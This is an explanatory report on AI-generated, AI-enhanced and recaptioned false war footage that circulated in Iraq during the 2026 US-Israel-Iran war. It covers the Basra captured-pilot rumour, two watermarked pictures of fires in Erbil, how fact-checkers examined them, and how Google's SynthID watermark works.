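# AI-fabricated strike footage in Iraq during the 2026 US-Israel-Iran war

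## The war in Iraq and the kinds of false footage

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, and the fighting reached neighbouring Iraq the same day. Until a ceasefire on 8 April, drones, rockets, missiles and aircraft struck bases, oil sites, hotels and homes there. Real and false videos and pictures of the attacks spread through Iraqi social media. Some of the false ones were made with generative AI, which produces images and video from written requests. The Iraqi outlet Shafaq News described the problem in a report of 23 March.

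A viewer in Basra or Erbil had to judge such a clip by comparing it with what was happening nearby. That was hard to establish because several parties were striking Iraq at once and some did not acknowledge their strikes.

### Who was striking whom

Both sides had people and equipment in Iraq. American soldiers and diplomats worked at Victory Base (also called Camp Victory), a long-used US complex beside Baghdad International Airport, and at the embassy in Baghdad's Green Zone, the fortified government district. More US troops were at Erbil airport and at Harir, in the self-governing Kurdistan Region in the north. Drones and rockets hit or threatened all of these places, according to Shafaq News' *Multiple actors, one battlefield* (2026), a survey of the war's first five weeks. Iran-backed Iraqi armed groups claimed most of the attacks under a shared name, the Islamic Resistance in Iraq.

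In Iraq, US and Israeli strikes mainly hit the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF; in Arabic, Hashd al-Shaabi), a state-recognised umbrella organisation of mostly Shia armed groups, several of them aligned with Iran. The PMF grew out of the volunteers who took up arms against the Islamic State in 2014, and it has formally answered to the prime minister since 2016.

The PMF and the Islamic Resistance overlap. Rosen and al Obeidi explain in *It Seems Like Blind American Ignorance*, an April 2026 report for Drop Site News, that a faction such as Kata'ib Hezbollah contributes some men to the PMF, where they draw state salaries and do ordinary security work. The faction keeps other men outside the state's chain of command, pays them from other sources and uses them to attack Americans. A bomb on a PMF building could therefore kill people who had launched drones at a US base, or Iraqi state employees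 who had not.

Each description fits some of the dead. In March, the PMF insisted that the headquarters it had lost played no part in attacks on American bases. But Long War Journal's *Dozens of airstrikes target Iran-backed militias across Iraq* (2026) pointed out that the strikes had killed members of Kata'ib Hezbollah and other groups in the Islamic Resistance. Rosen and al Obeidi cite the PMF's 31st Brigade as a contrasting case. Its parent group is not on any US sanctions list, and local news reported that the brigade was attacked at least three times.

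Iran also fired into Iraq directly. Its Revolutionary Guard claimed strikes on Iranian Kurdish opposition parties, which keep camps and offices in the Kurdistan Region. Missiles also hit the Peshmerga, the Region's armed forces. *Iran War Day 39* (2026), a post on the blog Musings on Iraq, which compiles Iraqi press reports each day, called Iraq the only country that both sides were attacking.

### From 28 February to the ceasefire

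The dates below are a selection. Strikes came almost daily, and many of them never acquired a confirmed author.

- 28 February, Babil province: about four hours after the first strikes on Iran, US forces hit a Kata'ib Hezbollah position south of Baghdad, Rosen and al Obeidi report.
- First week of March, Kurdistan Region: the Iraqi factions concentrated on the north while Washington was hinting that it might mobilise Iranian Kurdish groups near the border, according to ACLED, an organisation that records political violence.
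- 7 March onwards, Baghdad: the factions turned to more prominent targets, the US embassy among them.
- 8 March, Erbil: an attack on the international airport killed a security officer, as Shafaq News' *Iraq casualties* (2026) records.
- 12 March, Makhmour: a drone killed a French soldier at a site where French troops were training local forces. On the same day a US refuelling aircraft crashed in western Iraq and its six crew died.
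- 13 March, nationwide: Shafaq News' *Drone incidents reported across 14 Iraqi provinces in latest escalation* listed targets from the Syrian border to the oilfields of Basra.
- 16 March, Baghdad: a drone struck the Al-Rasheed Hotel, where foreign diplomats and journalists often stay. Iraqi authorities reported no casualties.
- 24 March, Habbaniyah and Soran: an airstrike on a base in Anbar province killed the PMF's operations commander there and 14 others, the Iraqi outlet 964media reported. In the north, ballistic missiles killed six Peshmerga. Iranian officials later called that a mistake, according to the Region's president, Nechirvan Barzani.
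- 25 March, Habbaniyah: an American A-10 attack plane returned to the base. Witnesses told Rosen and al Obeidi that it fired on the medical staff who had come to search for the wounded. Seven Iraqi soldiers died.
- 7 April, Baghdad and Basra: strikes hit several districts of the capital, and a missile destroyed a house in Khor al-Zubayr in the far south.
- 8 April: Washington and Tehran announced a two-week ceasefire.

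Observers disagree about how the embassy came into the war. ACLED describes the deadlier American and Israeli strikes as a response to the factions' move against high-profile sites. Rosen and al Obeidi instead say that the factions at first declared the embassy off limits, and dropped that rule after the Americans bombed two homes in crowded parts of central Baghdad.

Basic facts were uncertain even for the most visible attacks. On the night of 7 April, a father and his eight-year-old son died in a residential building in al-Amiriya, in western Baghdad. Musings on Iraq attributes the deaths to a rocket, but Airwars (2026), which documents civilian harm, reported only that a drone, a projectile or both had crashed into the building. Kuwait was blamed for an attack in Khor al-Zubayr, and a crowd sacked the courtyard of the Kuwaiti consulate in Basra. Musings on Iraq describes a US or Israeli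 strike as much more likely. It reports five deaths, while headlines in its own list of sources report three.

People who received a video of a supposed explosion had no official record to check it against. In mid-March the United States had not commented on any offensive operations in Iraq, and by early April neither Washington nor Israel had confirmed hitting the PMF positions that Shafaq News surveyed. When Drop Site News asked, a US Central Command spokesman said only that American forces had acted in response to militia attacks. Shafaq News noted in its report on the 14 provinces that the Iraqi side had published no full list of the places hit. Debris from intercepted drones was also falling on residential neighbourhoods, so a loud bang and a column of smoke could mean a strike, an interception or the wreckage from one.

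### How many strikes

The most quoted total is 138 US attacks on Iraq up to 7 April. Rosen and al Obeidi published it with a breakdown of the dead: more than 73 PMF fighters, 10 soldiers, three people from the Interior Ministry and six civilians. They attribute the figures to Iraqi officials and cite no document. Shafaq News wrote on 8 April that the federal government had issued no casualty breakdown, so these figures are best read as a count that officials gave to reporters.

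Other tallies are hard to reconcile with it. Rudaw's *PMF hit over 80 times* reports the PMF's own data up to 2 April, and Kurdistan24's *Popular Mobilization Forces Reports 350 Casualties From US-Israeli Strikes* gives the total that the PMF announced after the ceasefire.

| Count | Up to | Strikes | PMF dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMF data, in Rudaw | 2 April | 83 | 73 |
| Press reports, in Musings on Iraq | 6 April | no figure | 95 |
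| Iraqi officials, in Rosen and al Obeidi | 7 April | 138 | more than 73 |
| Shafaq News | 8 April | about 77 | about 80 |
| PMF statement, in Kurdistan24 | 8 April | 145 | 80 |

The PMF's figures are the oddest. In six days its count of strikes rose by 62 and its count of deaths by seven, while its count of wounded rose from 61 to 270. The PMF may have changed how it counted or added earlier cases, which is more likely than a surge of strikes that killed few people in the last days of the war. The sources agree more closely on PMF deaths, with totals between 73 and 95 fighters. Civilian deaths are the weakest part of every count, and Shafaq News said it could not independently confirm individual ones.

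Claims by the other side vary just as much. By mid-March the Islamic Resistance had claimed more than 290 attacks on US forces in the region. Shafaq News put the claims at nearly 450 on 3 April, while Rudaw reported that Iran-backed groups had claimed more than 750 in Iraq alone by 2 April. In July, CENTCOM's *U.S., Saudi Forces Strike Iran-Backed Terrorist Sites in Iraq* (2026) reported more than 600 attempted attacks by Iraqi militias on US citizens and facilities between February and April.

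### Baghdad between Washington and Tehran

The Iraqi government tried to stay out of a war that part of its own security forces had joined. After airstrikes killed nearly 30 PMF fighters near al-Qaim, on the Syrian border, Prime Minister Mohammed Shia al-Sudani said he would not let the country become "a ground for settling scores", according to Rudaw's *Nearly 30 PMF fighters killed in western Iraq strikes*. His national security adviser called the attack terrorism and a violation of sovereignty, and the government's Security Media Cell, which issues official statements on security incidents, also condemned it. Daily Sabah's *US strikes Iran-backed PMF base in Iraq for 2nd day, killing 7* reported that Baghdad condemned attacks on foreign soldiers and diplomatic missions as well. Iraqi factions carried out most of those attacks.

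The Habbaniyah strike of 24 March made this balancing harder. Al-Sudani called an emergency meeting of the Ministerial Council for National Security, which told the Foreign Ministry to summon the American chargé d'affaires and the Iranian ambassador, the latter presumably over the missiles that had hit the Peshmerga. The council also gave the PMF and the regular forces a "right to respond" to air attacks on their bases. The ruling coalition of Shia parties backed the decision and added that only the state could decide on war. But some of the men given this right belonged to factions that were already carrying out attacks, and nobody in Baghdad could limit them to defending their own bases.

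Those factions also targeted the Iraqi state. The Defence Ministry said that on 7 April Iraqi air defences shot down drones aimed at a radar on the Ain al-Asad air base in Anbar. Musings on Iraq interpreted this as an attempt to disable the army's warning system, probably because the factions suspected the government of passing what the system detected to the Americans.

### After April

The ceasefire was shaky from the start. Akram al-Kaabi, leader of the Nujaba faction, rejected any truce that left out Lebanon, where Israel was still bombing. Large-scale strikes on Iraq resumed on 28 July Washington time (29 July in Iraq), when American and Saudi aircraft attacked what CENTCOM called militia weapons and logistics sites. The strikes were a response to more than 30 drone attacks on US forces and Saudi energy sites within 72 hours. The PMF reported at least 20 dead, including several Iranians,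 according to Al-Monitor's *US-Saudi strikes in Iraq kill 20, including Iranians* (2026). *Aftermath of Deadly US-Saudi Airstrikes on Iraq's PMF Captured on Video* (Devadasan, 2026) also reports 32 wounded and places the bases in seven provinces.

President Trump said that the Iraqi government had coordinated the joint US-Saudi strikes with Washington. Baghdad condemned them, and Iraq's new prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, called off a planned visit to Saudi Arabia, as DeCamp reports in *Joint US-Saudi Strikes on Iraq Kill 20 PMF Fighters* (2026), written for the anti-war outlet Antiwar.com.

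On 30 September the US-led coalition left its last base in Iraq. Alhurra's *U.S. Ends Military Mission in Iraq After More Than Two Decades* (2026) notes that the Iran-backed groups were still armed and that Kurdish officials feared losing the coalition's air defences.

### Three kinds of false footage

The false footage from this war is of three kinds. Only two involve AI, though people tend to call any misleading war clip "AI".

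AI-generated footage is video or pictures that show no real event and were created entirely by a generative model. For example, someone might ask a video generator for missiles bursting over Kirkuk at night, then post the result as real footage filmed from a rooftop.

An AI-enhanced image starts from a real photograph. For example, someone might use an AI tool to sharpen a dim phone picture of smoke above a warehouse, and the tool might add details that weren't in the original, such as taller flames or a collapsed wall. The fire was real, but the image shows its size or details inaccurately.

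Recaptioned footage is genuine video from another time or place, or footage from a video game, that someone falsely captions as a current event. Making it requires no AI. A typical case would be video of a refinery fire in another country, reposted as a fire at Iraq's Baiji refinery.

A check that exposes one kind of false footage can give false reassurance about another. Investigators can check AI-generated footage for a watermark such as SynthID, an invisible mark that Google embeds in the output of its AI tools and can read with its own detector. Finding the mark is strong evidence that a Google tool produced or altered the picture, but not finding it proves little, since the maker may have used another company's model. AI detectors cover more models but only estimate the probability that a picture or video came from AI. Older methods still help, namely comparing the buildings in the clip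 with maps and satellite images, and checking whether anyone else in a city of a million people filmed the same explosion.

With an AI-enhanced image, the same watermark test can lead a careful checker to make the opposite error. The detector finds the watermark, the checker declares the picture fake, and readers conclude that there was no fire. To separate the real damage from what the AI tool added, checkers need the original photograph or other pictures of the same scene.

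Recaptioned footage is real, so an AI detector cannot show that its caption is false. A detector that finds no sign of AI in a video of a ten-year-old explosion is correct, but the result does not prove that the explosion happened last night in Baghdad. The useful check is a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of the same frames online. One copy from before 28 February 2026 is enough to show that the footage is not from this war.

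## What Shafaq News reported, and the pilot said to be captured in Basra

All of these checks require a specific clip. Shafaq News' *Fake war, real impact* (23 March 2026) describes many types of false footage but doesn't describe any one clip in enough detail for a reader to find it.

### The list of 23 March

According to Shafaq News, the false material on Iraqi social media included:

- drone strikes on US bases in Iraq
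- large fires after missile attacks, in provinces such as al-Anbar in the west and Nineveh in the north
- missile interceptions, drone crashes and airstrikes
- explosions and military convoys
- satellite images and ballistic missile launches, which people shared as live developments
- footage from earlier wars and from video games
- a picture of a pilot supposedly captured in Basra.

Shafaq News says outright that AI produced the scenes of explosions and convoys. It describes most of the other items with words such as "fabricated" and "staged", which could mean AI-generated footage, an AI-enhanced image or an old clip with a new caption. The headline is about AI, but the list doesn't show how much of the material involved it.

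The report names no accounts, links to no posts and gives no count. It mentions "millions of views" within hours, but in a passage about the whole regional war, not about any particular video. Most of the rest is comments from Iraqis and experts, plus a passage on how the Communications and Media Commission, the media regulator, was monitoring accounts.

Millions of views is plausible for the region. Noon Post's *كيف تحول الـ AI إلى جبهة دعائية موازية خلال الحرب على إيران؟* (2026), an Arabic article on AI propaganda published a day before the Shafaq report, cites a count by the analytics company Cyabra. In two weeks, Cyabra found more than 110 false pictures and videos with over 145 million views in total, an average of about 1.3 million each. But that count includes recycled footage as well as AI fabrications, and it covers the whole war. Noon Post's examples are set in places such as Tel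 Aviv, Dubai and Bahrain, and none is set in Iraq.

Several of the types that Shafaq News lists did appear during the war. Channels TV's *Fake AI Satellite Imagery Spurs US-Iran War Disinformation* describes an image posted by an Iranian news outlet that purported to show a devastated US base in Qatar. Noon Post adds that fact-checkers traced it to a 2025 picture of a base in Bahrain and that it had been partly altered with AI. The US fact-checking site PolitiFact matched a 1 March X post to BBC video of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin, China. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, found the same mixture of AI and old material in posts about the war.

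Iraqis use the same platforms, so the list plausibly describes what reached their phones. It is weaker evidence that people were making much false footage of Iraq itself. Shafaq News is the only source for what it says about the fires in al-Anbar and Nineveh.

A second Iraqi outlet, Jummar, offers some corroboration. Nabil (2026) wrote there on 31 March, in *A War Without Images*, that many Iraqis had helped spread AI fakes because they could not recognise them or because the fakes matched what they wanted to believe. However, Nabil cites no survey, and his examples, which include a supposed hit on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln and frightened Israeli soldiers, also come from outside Iraq.

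### Basra, 5 March

The picture of the pilot is the most specific item on the list. Shafaq News reports in one sentence that the picture circulated widely, that it was falsely said to show a pilot captured after his aircraft came down in Basra, and that "authorities" later debunked it. It does not name the authorities or give a date.

The rumour behind the picture is almost certainly the one that spread on Thursday 5 March, eighteen days before the report. Kurdistan24's *US Central Command Rejects Reports of American Fighter Jet Shot Down* gives the fullest version. Unnamed security sources in Basra claimed that a fighter jet had crashed at 10 pm in the Karma area of Abu Sukhayr district, behind Basra International Airport. They said that Iraqi National Security forces, airport guards and the service that protects public facilities had captured two American pilots and taken them to a secure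 place for investigation.

While one account had Iraqi forces already holding two men, the Basra Police Command announced late on Thursday that its units were searching for one American pilot, according to Egypt Independent's *US aircraft crashes in Iraq; search underway for missing pilot*. The Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV credits Al Jazeera Arabic with the first report of the search, and says the police spoke of a crash and had not found the pilot.

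The police statement made the rumour much harder to dismiss than an ordinary social media hoax, because anyone looking for confirmation that night would have found a major broadcaster quoting an Iraqi police force. But the police search is poor evidence that an aircraft came down. Al Bawaba's *U.S. fighter jet shot down over Basra, Iraq* (2026) reported that the police went out after witnesses described a strike on an aircraft, so the police may have known no more than the witnesses did.

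Al Bawaba, citing Iraqi sources, stated the shoot-down as fact in its headline and first sentence, and called the pilot's capture unconfirmed only further down. The story is timestamped 08:43 GMT on 5 March, many hours before the supposed crash, but it was probably published twelve hours later than that. It mentions an attack on energy facilities in Bahrain, and The Muslim News' *US denies fighter jet downed in Iraq as Israel–Iran war escalates* dates a missile strike on a Bahraini refinery to Thursday evening. Publication at 8:43 pm GMT, which is 11:43 pm in Basra, would also fit the rest of the chronology.

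In *Iraqis Put $1 Million Bounty on Head of U.S. Pilot*, an article for the aviation site AvBrief, Niles repeated another part of the rumour, that Ashab al-Kahf had offered the bounty and hundreds of people had joined the search. Niles calls Ashab al-Kahf a tribe, but it is a pro-Iranian armed group, and he attributes the story only to "reports out of the Middle East". The bounty remains unconfirmed.

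### Who denied it

On 5 March, US Central Command (CENTCOM) said on X that rumours of a US fighter jet being shot down over Basra were "baseless and NOT TRUE".

This statement denied a shoot-down but left open an accidental crash, which was what the Basra police had described. Niles pointed out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials had declined to comment on a possible crash. NewsX's *Viral Videos Spark Rumors of US Jet Crash in Basrah* says that CENTCOM first denied a crash and then narrowed its wording, but Kurdistan24 and The Muslim News, which both quote the post, mention no such change. Samaa TV reported that CENTCOM had made no statement, then reproduced the statement. According to The Muslim News, a US defence official ruled out a crash, telling reporters that there had been no American aircraft losses in Iraq.

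As a party to the war, the US military had a motive to hide a captured pilot, but its prompt disclosure of other aircraft losses that month makes a cover-up less likely. CENTCOM published *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) on 2 March, the day of the incident. It also published *Loss of U.S. KC-135 Over Iraq* (2026) on the day a refuelling aircraft crashed in western Iraq, a week after the Basra rumour. However, CENTCOM blamed neither loss on the enemy, so both were easier to admit.

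The lack of physical evidence is a stronger reason to doubt the story. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on 3 April, photographs of debris and an ejection seat circulated the same day, and Gizmodo reported that CNN had found the seat consistent with that type of jet. The Basra rumour gave a precise location beside a city's airport and had police, and supposedly militiamen, searching the area. Yet NewsX noted that no video or established news outlet had confirmed a shoot-down. The story was very probably false.

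It is unclear which authorities Shafaq News meant. It may have meant CENTCOM, since the identifiable denials are American, or an Iraqi body whose statement it does not cite. The Basra police, the one Iraqi authority named in the coverage of that night, had lent the rumour support.

### Why Basra was a believable place

Basra province borders both Kuwait and Iran, and reports of downed American jets had been coming from both countries all week. On 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es by mistake. Egypt Independent reported that Iran's Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters, a central military command, claimed to have shot down an F-15 near the Kuwaiti-Iraqi border.

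The Week's *Was a US F-15E jet shot down over Iran?* (2026) describes videos that appeared on the night of Wednesday 4 March and prompted speculation that an F-15E had been lost over south-western Iran. Turkish outlets reported that Israeli and American forces had rescued the crew. According to bne IntelliNews' *CENTCOM denies Iran's claim it shot down F-15E Strike Eagle* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that it had hit the jet and that the aircraft had crashed near Iran's south-western border.

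Reports quickly confused the two rumours. bne IntelliNews quotes CENTCOM's "baseless and not true" as a reply to the Revolutionary Guard, but in the post that other outlets reproduce, those words are about Basra. Al-Khabar Al-Yemeni reported in *News of an American aircraft downed in Basra* that Iran had shot down the Basra jet, and that Hebrew media had confirmed another loss in western Iran. NewsX links the Basra rumour to the incident in Kuwait, which it says had fuelled speculation. So by Thursday night many people had already heard that American aircrew were on the ground nearby, which was true in Kuwait.

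### What is known of the picture

Two kinds of visual material accompanied the rumour. One was a video of someone descending by parachute while a resident comments on the scene. Al-Khabar Al-Yemeni, a Yemeni site, presented it as footage from Basra and added that Iraqi platforms were reporting the pilot in custody, though it acknowledged that no government had confirmed this. NewsX reported that the clip had just over 32,000 views, a modest number for this war.

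The other was still pictures, and only NewsX gives any information about how they were made. It says that users shared pictures "identified as AI-generated content" in connection with the pilot's supposed capture by Iraqi forces, but it doesn't say who identified them or how. Elsewhere in the article, NewsX is less sure and says the situation "may involve" AI-generated visuals. The only checker it names is Grok, the chatbot built into X, and it cites Grok on whether a jet had been shot down, not on how the pictures were made.

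Shafaq News does not say that AI generated its picture, and NewsX does not give enough detail to establish that both outlets are describing the same picture. The account that first posted it is unknown. The picture could have been AI-generated or an old photograph of another prisoner, and calling it an AI fake is a guess until someone produces the file and tests it.

### The pilot who did come down in Kuwait

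A picture from three days earlier got much closer scrutiny. Rowe reports in *Moment US jet pilot is taken into custody after being shot down* that after the Kuwaiti air defences hit the three F-15Es, local people found one of the pilots and his weapons officer and handed them to the Kuwaiti authorities, who took them for medical checks. A sharp, dramatic photograph of a Kuwaiti man confronting a kneeling pilot then spread online, and some media outlets published it.

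The pilot in the photograph seems to have four fingers on each hand. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, describe how fact-checkers at their news agency, AFP, examined the photograph. They found a SynthID watermark, but they also found a video of the same scene that had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. On Telegram they found an earlier version of the photograph that was blurry and lacked the detail in the pilot's face, but was otherwise identical. AI detectors rated the blurry version as real.

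AFP concluded that the sharp photograph may have been made from the blurry one. If so, it is an AI-enhanced image. A pilot did kneel in front of a Kuwaiti man, but a Google tool generated much of the detail that viewers saw in the pilot.

Fact-checkers disagree about what to call such a picture. In *Fake image of man in Kuwait confronting crashed US fighter pilot*, a check for the American site Snopes, Christensen accepted that someone might have enhanced an authentic image but still rated it fake, because Snopes treats all images made this way as fake. That rule is defensible, since nobody can trust the face or the hands, but the word "fake" can also make readers doubt that a pilot came down at all.

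No source says that anyone passed off the Kuwait picture as the Basra one. NewsX links the two events but not the pictures. Still, comparison with the Kuwait case shows how little anyone has established about Basra. AFP needed a second recording, a confirmed location and an earlier copy before it could say what was real in the Kuwait case, whereas no one has published even a watermark test of the Basra picture.

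### Other prisoners, March to July

False footage throughout the war often showed captured Americans, usually held by Iran. MEAWW's *Are the images showing American soldiers detained in Iran real?* reports that on 3 March an X user claimed the Revolutionary Guard was holding soldiers from Delta Force, a US special forces unit. Pictures of the supposed captives spread in several languages, including Arabic. eWeek's *AI War Propaganda?* (2026) dates their rapid spread on X and Facebook to 5 March, the day of the Basra rumour.

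Full Fact's *Viral images of ‘US soldiers captured in Iran’ are AI-generated* examined three of these pictures and found SynthID in each. Uncropped copies also had the diamond that Google's Gemini chatbot adds to its images, and one picture bore the date 18 April 2026, which was still in the future at the time. The US had not committed ground troops to Iran. Some posts gave the story some plausibility by linking it to a real operation, saying that the prisoners were the men who had seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

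Another picture showed Iranian soldiers leading three Americans away from a downed B-2 stealth bomber. American B-2s had struck Iran, but Full Fact found no credible report that anyone had shot one down, and rated the image fake.

At the end of March, one AI-generated video circulated with two different claims. Annie Lab's *Video showing Iran’s capture of US and Israeli soldiers is AI-generated* (2026) describes a 16-second clip of bound men on a sandy coast. An X user posted it on 29 March, claiming the men were Israeli soldiers captured by Iran, and the post got more than 15,000 likes in three days. Another user claimed they were 43 Americans captured in the Strait of Hormuz and got over 6,000 likes, even though the men wear Israeli flag patches.

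In April, the posters could exploit the case of a real missing airman. Lee and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Iran shot down an F-15E on Friday 3 April and promised a reward for the "enemy pilot". American forces rescued one crew member quickly, but the other was missing until President Trump announced his rescue early on Sunday. For about two days, a report that Iran had captured an American could have been true.

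False pictures of the capture came from several places:

- Misbar's *AI-Generated Image Does Not Show U.S. Pilot Captured by Iranian Revolutionary Guard* (2026) deals with a picture of a blindfolded pilot beside an Iranian flag.
- Payne (2026), in *FAKE Image Shows 'Captured' American In Iran Wearing Authentic U.S. Military Uniform*, traced another to an Arabic X post of 5 April, which presented the capture as an official announcement by the Revolutionary Guard. It contained SynthID.
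- Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show American F-15 Pilot Captured By Iran*, identified a genuine video of Colonel David Eberly, whom Iraq took prisoner in 1991 after his F-15 came down there.
- Soch Fact Check examined a genuine clip that probably shows a military exercise in Libya. The Express Tribune found that a Libyan outlet had posted it on 2 March, and that posts with the false caption had reached 2.5 million views.

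Neither check connects the Libyan clip with the parachute video from Basra.

Other pictures showed the same airmen being rescued rather than captured. *Fake AI Photo of F-15 Crew Rescue in Iran Spreads* (2026), a Military.com article, describes an AI-generated photograph of the rescue that appeared hours after Trump's announcement and that several prominent Republican officials shared as real. PolitiFact reported that one X post with a rescue picture had more than 791,000 views. The US military had released no images of either rescue, so people had no real ones for comparison.

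Rumours about American prisoners continued into the summer. On 17 July the Egyptian newspaper El Watan reported another CENTCOM denial, this time of Iranian rumours about US soldiers. Its headline, *الجيش الأمريكي ينفي مقتل أو اختطاف أي من قواته في الشرق الأوسط* (2026), translates as "US military denies that any of its forces in the Middle East were killed or abducted".

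## Two pictures of fires in Erbil: one generated, one exaggerated

Nobody is known to have tested the Basra picture, but fact-checkers tested two pictures of fires in Erbil, the capital of the Kurdistan Region, during the first ten days of the war. One supposedly showed an ammunition depot burning at a US base, and the other showed a huge blaze near the airport. Both contained a hidden watermark, which meant that an AI tool had produced or altered them. There is no good evidence that the depot fire happened. The fire near the airport was real, but an AI tool had made it look much bigger.

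### Erbil on 1 March

Early on Sunday 1 March, the second day of the war, loud explosions sounded near Erbil International Airport, part of which was used by US-led coalition troops. AFP's *Explosions, smoke near Iraq airport hosting US-led troops* (2026) reported that an AFP journalist saw thick black smoke rising from the airport area. The New Region's *Pro-Iran militia attacks US military base in Erbil* (2026) described a massive plume over the city. A photo caption in The New Arab's *Drones hit oil sites, target militants in Iraq* placed a fire at the airport itself.

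None of these reports identifies what burned. The New Arab's *Erbil under the crossfire of the US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) mentions no casualties or damage, but it describes an attack at 1:25 that afternoon, when coalition air defences shot down missiles and drones. The morning fire could have come from a direct hit or from falling wreckage.

It is also unclear who caused it. Saraya Awliya al-Dam, a pro-Iran Iraqi militia, said it had sent a squadron of drones against American bases in the city. The Kurdistan Region's Counter-Terrorism Directorate said Iran had launched drones at the airport and the US consulate, and Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick also call that day's attacks Iranian. All of them may be right, because there were many attacks. Rudaw counted more than ten missile and drone attacks since Saturday, most of them aimed at the airport, and the mayor of Harir reported two more strikes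 on the air base there, at 4:43 and 8:15 on Sunday morning.

Smoke also rose near the airport on days other than that Sunday. Shafaq News' *Harir Air Base in Erbil hit in twin morning strikes* reported columns of it on Saturday. The militia claimed another drone attack on the airport base on 4 March, in a statement that Airwars reproduces, and AFP's *Explosion, smoke near Erbil airport in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2026) reported an explosion and grey smoke on 6 March. A picture captioned "Erbil airport on fire" could therefore seem to fit several days.

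According to The New Arab, the authorities in Erbil restricted media coverage and took measures against civilians who tried to record the attacks. Genuine pictures were therefore probably scarcer than they would have been in another city, which makes the lack of a second video of an explosion weaker evidence that the first is false.

### The ammunition depot

Atkinson, a fact-checker at the Australian news agency AAP, published a check of the depot picture on 6 March. An Australian Facebook account had shared it with the claim that an Iranian drone had hit a US base in Erbil and set its ammunition depot on fire. The caption began "And another one bites the dust", then reported "secondary explosions" and a major fire at the point of impact, in the style of a military bulletin. Secondary explosions are blasts from munitions or fuel that the first hit sets off, so the phrase suggested that the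 drone had hit its target and that someone had been able to observe the result.

Atkinson ran the picture through a Google Images search, which found a hidden watermark, and concluded that AI had created it. The watermark was almost certainly SynthID, since Google's tools read that mark. The same account had posted a video that it called an Iranian missile strike on Jebel Ali, a port in the United Arab Emirates. The video was real but dated from July 2021, when a fire on a container ship caused an explosion there. The account was clearly unreliable, but it may have copied the Erbil picture from somebody else, and Atkinson does not trace the picture any further back.

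The check gives no date for the supposed strike, so the claim cannot be matched to a particular attack. Erbil's bases came under fire repeatedly in the week before 6 March, and the caption may have exaggerated a real attack. The depot fire itself, however, very probably did not happen. Reports from AFP, The New Region, The New Arab and Rudaw describe explosions, smoke and interceptions, and none mentions a burning ammunition depot. An army may keep quiet about losing a depot, but it would have trouble hiding the noise from a large city, where munitions could explode for hours and local outlets were reporting even attacks that hurt nobody.

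It is less certain that AI generated the whole picture. Atkinson reports finding the watermark but does not mention looking for an earlier photograph, and an altered photograph can carry the same watermark. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* was more careful about a false satellite image of a US base, saying the watermark confirmed that Google AI had generated "all or part" of it. The same wording would suit the depot picture. The simplest explanation is that AI generated all of it, since nobody has produced an original, but someone could also have used AI to alter a real photograph of smoke somewhere else.

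### The blaze near the airport

Social media users shared the second picture, which showed a huge blaze near Erbil airport, after the attacks of 1 March. According to Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, it also had a watermark, which AFP's fact-checkers identified as SynthID. They had the original version too, which showed the same scene with a far smaller fire and column of smoke, and less vivid colours.

The picture is therefore an AI-enhanced image. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick do not name the accounts that shared it, the person who took the original or the person who altered it. The motive is also unknown. Someone may have asked for a more frightening fire, or only for a sharper picture, and got bigger flames as a side effect.

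The fire in the original image is "far smaller" than in the altered version, but that doesn't mean it was trivial. Witnesses saw thick black smoke that morning. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026), a Pakistani newspaper's reprint of the same AFP article, includes an AFP photographer's picture of smoke near the airport on 1 March.

A third check shows how easily a fact-checker could have missed the real fire. In *AI-Generated Images Falsely Linked To US-Israel-Iran Conflict*, written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Alphonso (2026) examined a picture of a massive explosion and thick smoke. An X user had posted it on 1 March, saying that the "Iraqi resistance" had just lit up the American base in Erbil. Hive Moderation, a commercial AI detector, rated the picture 88.4% likely to be AI-generated, and Google's Gemini chatbot then reported a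 SynthID watermark. Alphonso concluded that the picture was fake.

BOOM's article notes that drones and missiles had struck at the base, but it does not mention a search for an original photograph. The picture may have been entirely invented, or it may have been the one AFP examined. The descriptions are similar, but neither article gives enough detail to tell. If it was the same picture, BOOM told its readers that the scene was synthetic, while AFP, working from the same file and watermark, told its readers that there had been a fire.

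### How SynthID marks a picture

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, explain how the watermark works. It depends on two neural networks. An encoder adds the mark and a decoder looks for it. Training them involves the following steps:

1. The encoder takes a picture and returns a copy with small changes to its pixels, too faint for a person to notice.
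2. Software edits the pictures at random in the ways that phones and social media apps do, for example by cropping, compressing or recolouring them.
3. The decoder receives pictures with and without the mark and has to tell them apart.
4. The training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping the visible difference between the original and the marked copy below a limit.

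In the paper's notation, the aim is

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $f$ is the encoder, $g$ is the decoder and $\tau$ is a random edit. The correct answer is $+1$ for a marked picture and $-1$ for an unmarked one, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The condition on the right keeps the watermark invisible by limiting $d$, which measures how different the marked copy looks, to a maximum $\epsilon$ set by the designers. A larger $\epsilon$ would make the mark easier to detect after heavy editing, but people might see it.

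When someone makes a picture with a Google tool, the encoder adds the mark to the finished image. The pattern depends on the picture's content, which makes it hard to copy from one image to another. When a fact-checker uploads a copy, the decoder calculates a score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a detection. Google's engineers choose the threshold by testing pictures they already know to be marked or unmarked, so that false alarms stay rare. The system can also return an inconclusive result when the score is unclear.

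Gowal and colleagues chose to watermark finished pictures so that one system could serve all of Google's current and future image models. The encoder needs no information about how a picture was made, so it can watermark both an invented depot fire and a real photograph with enlarged flames.

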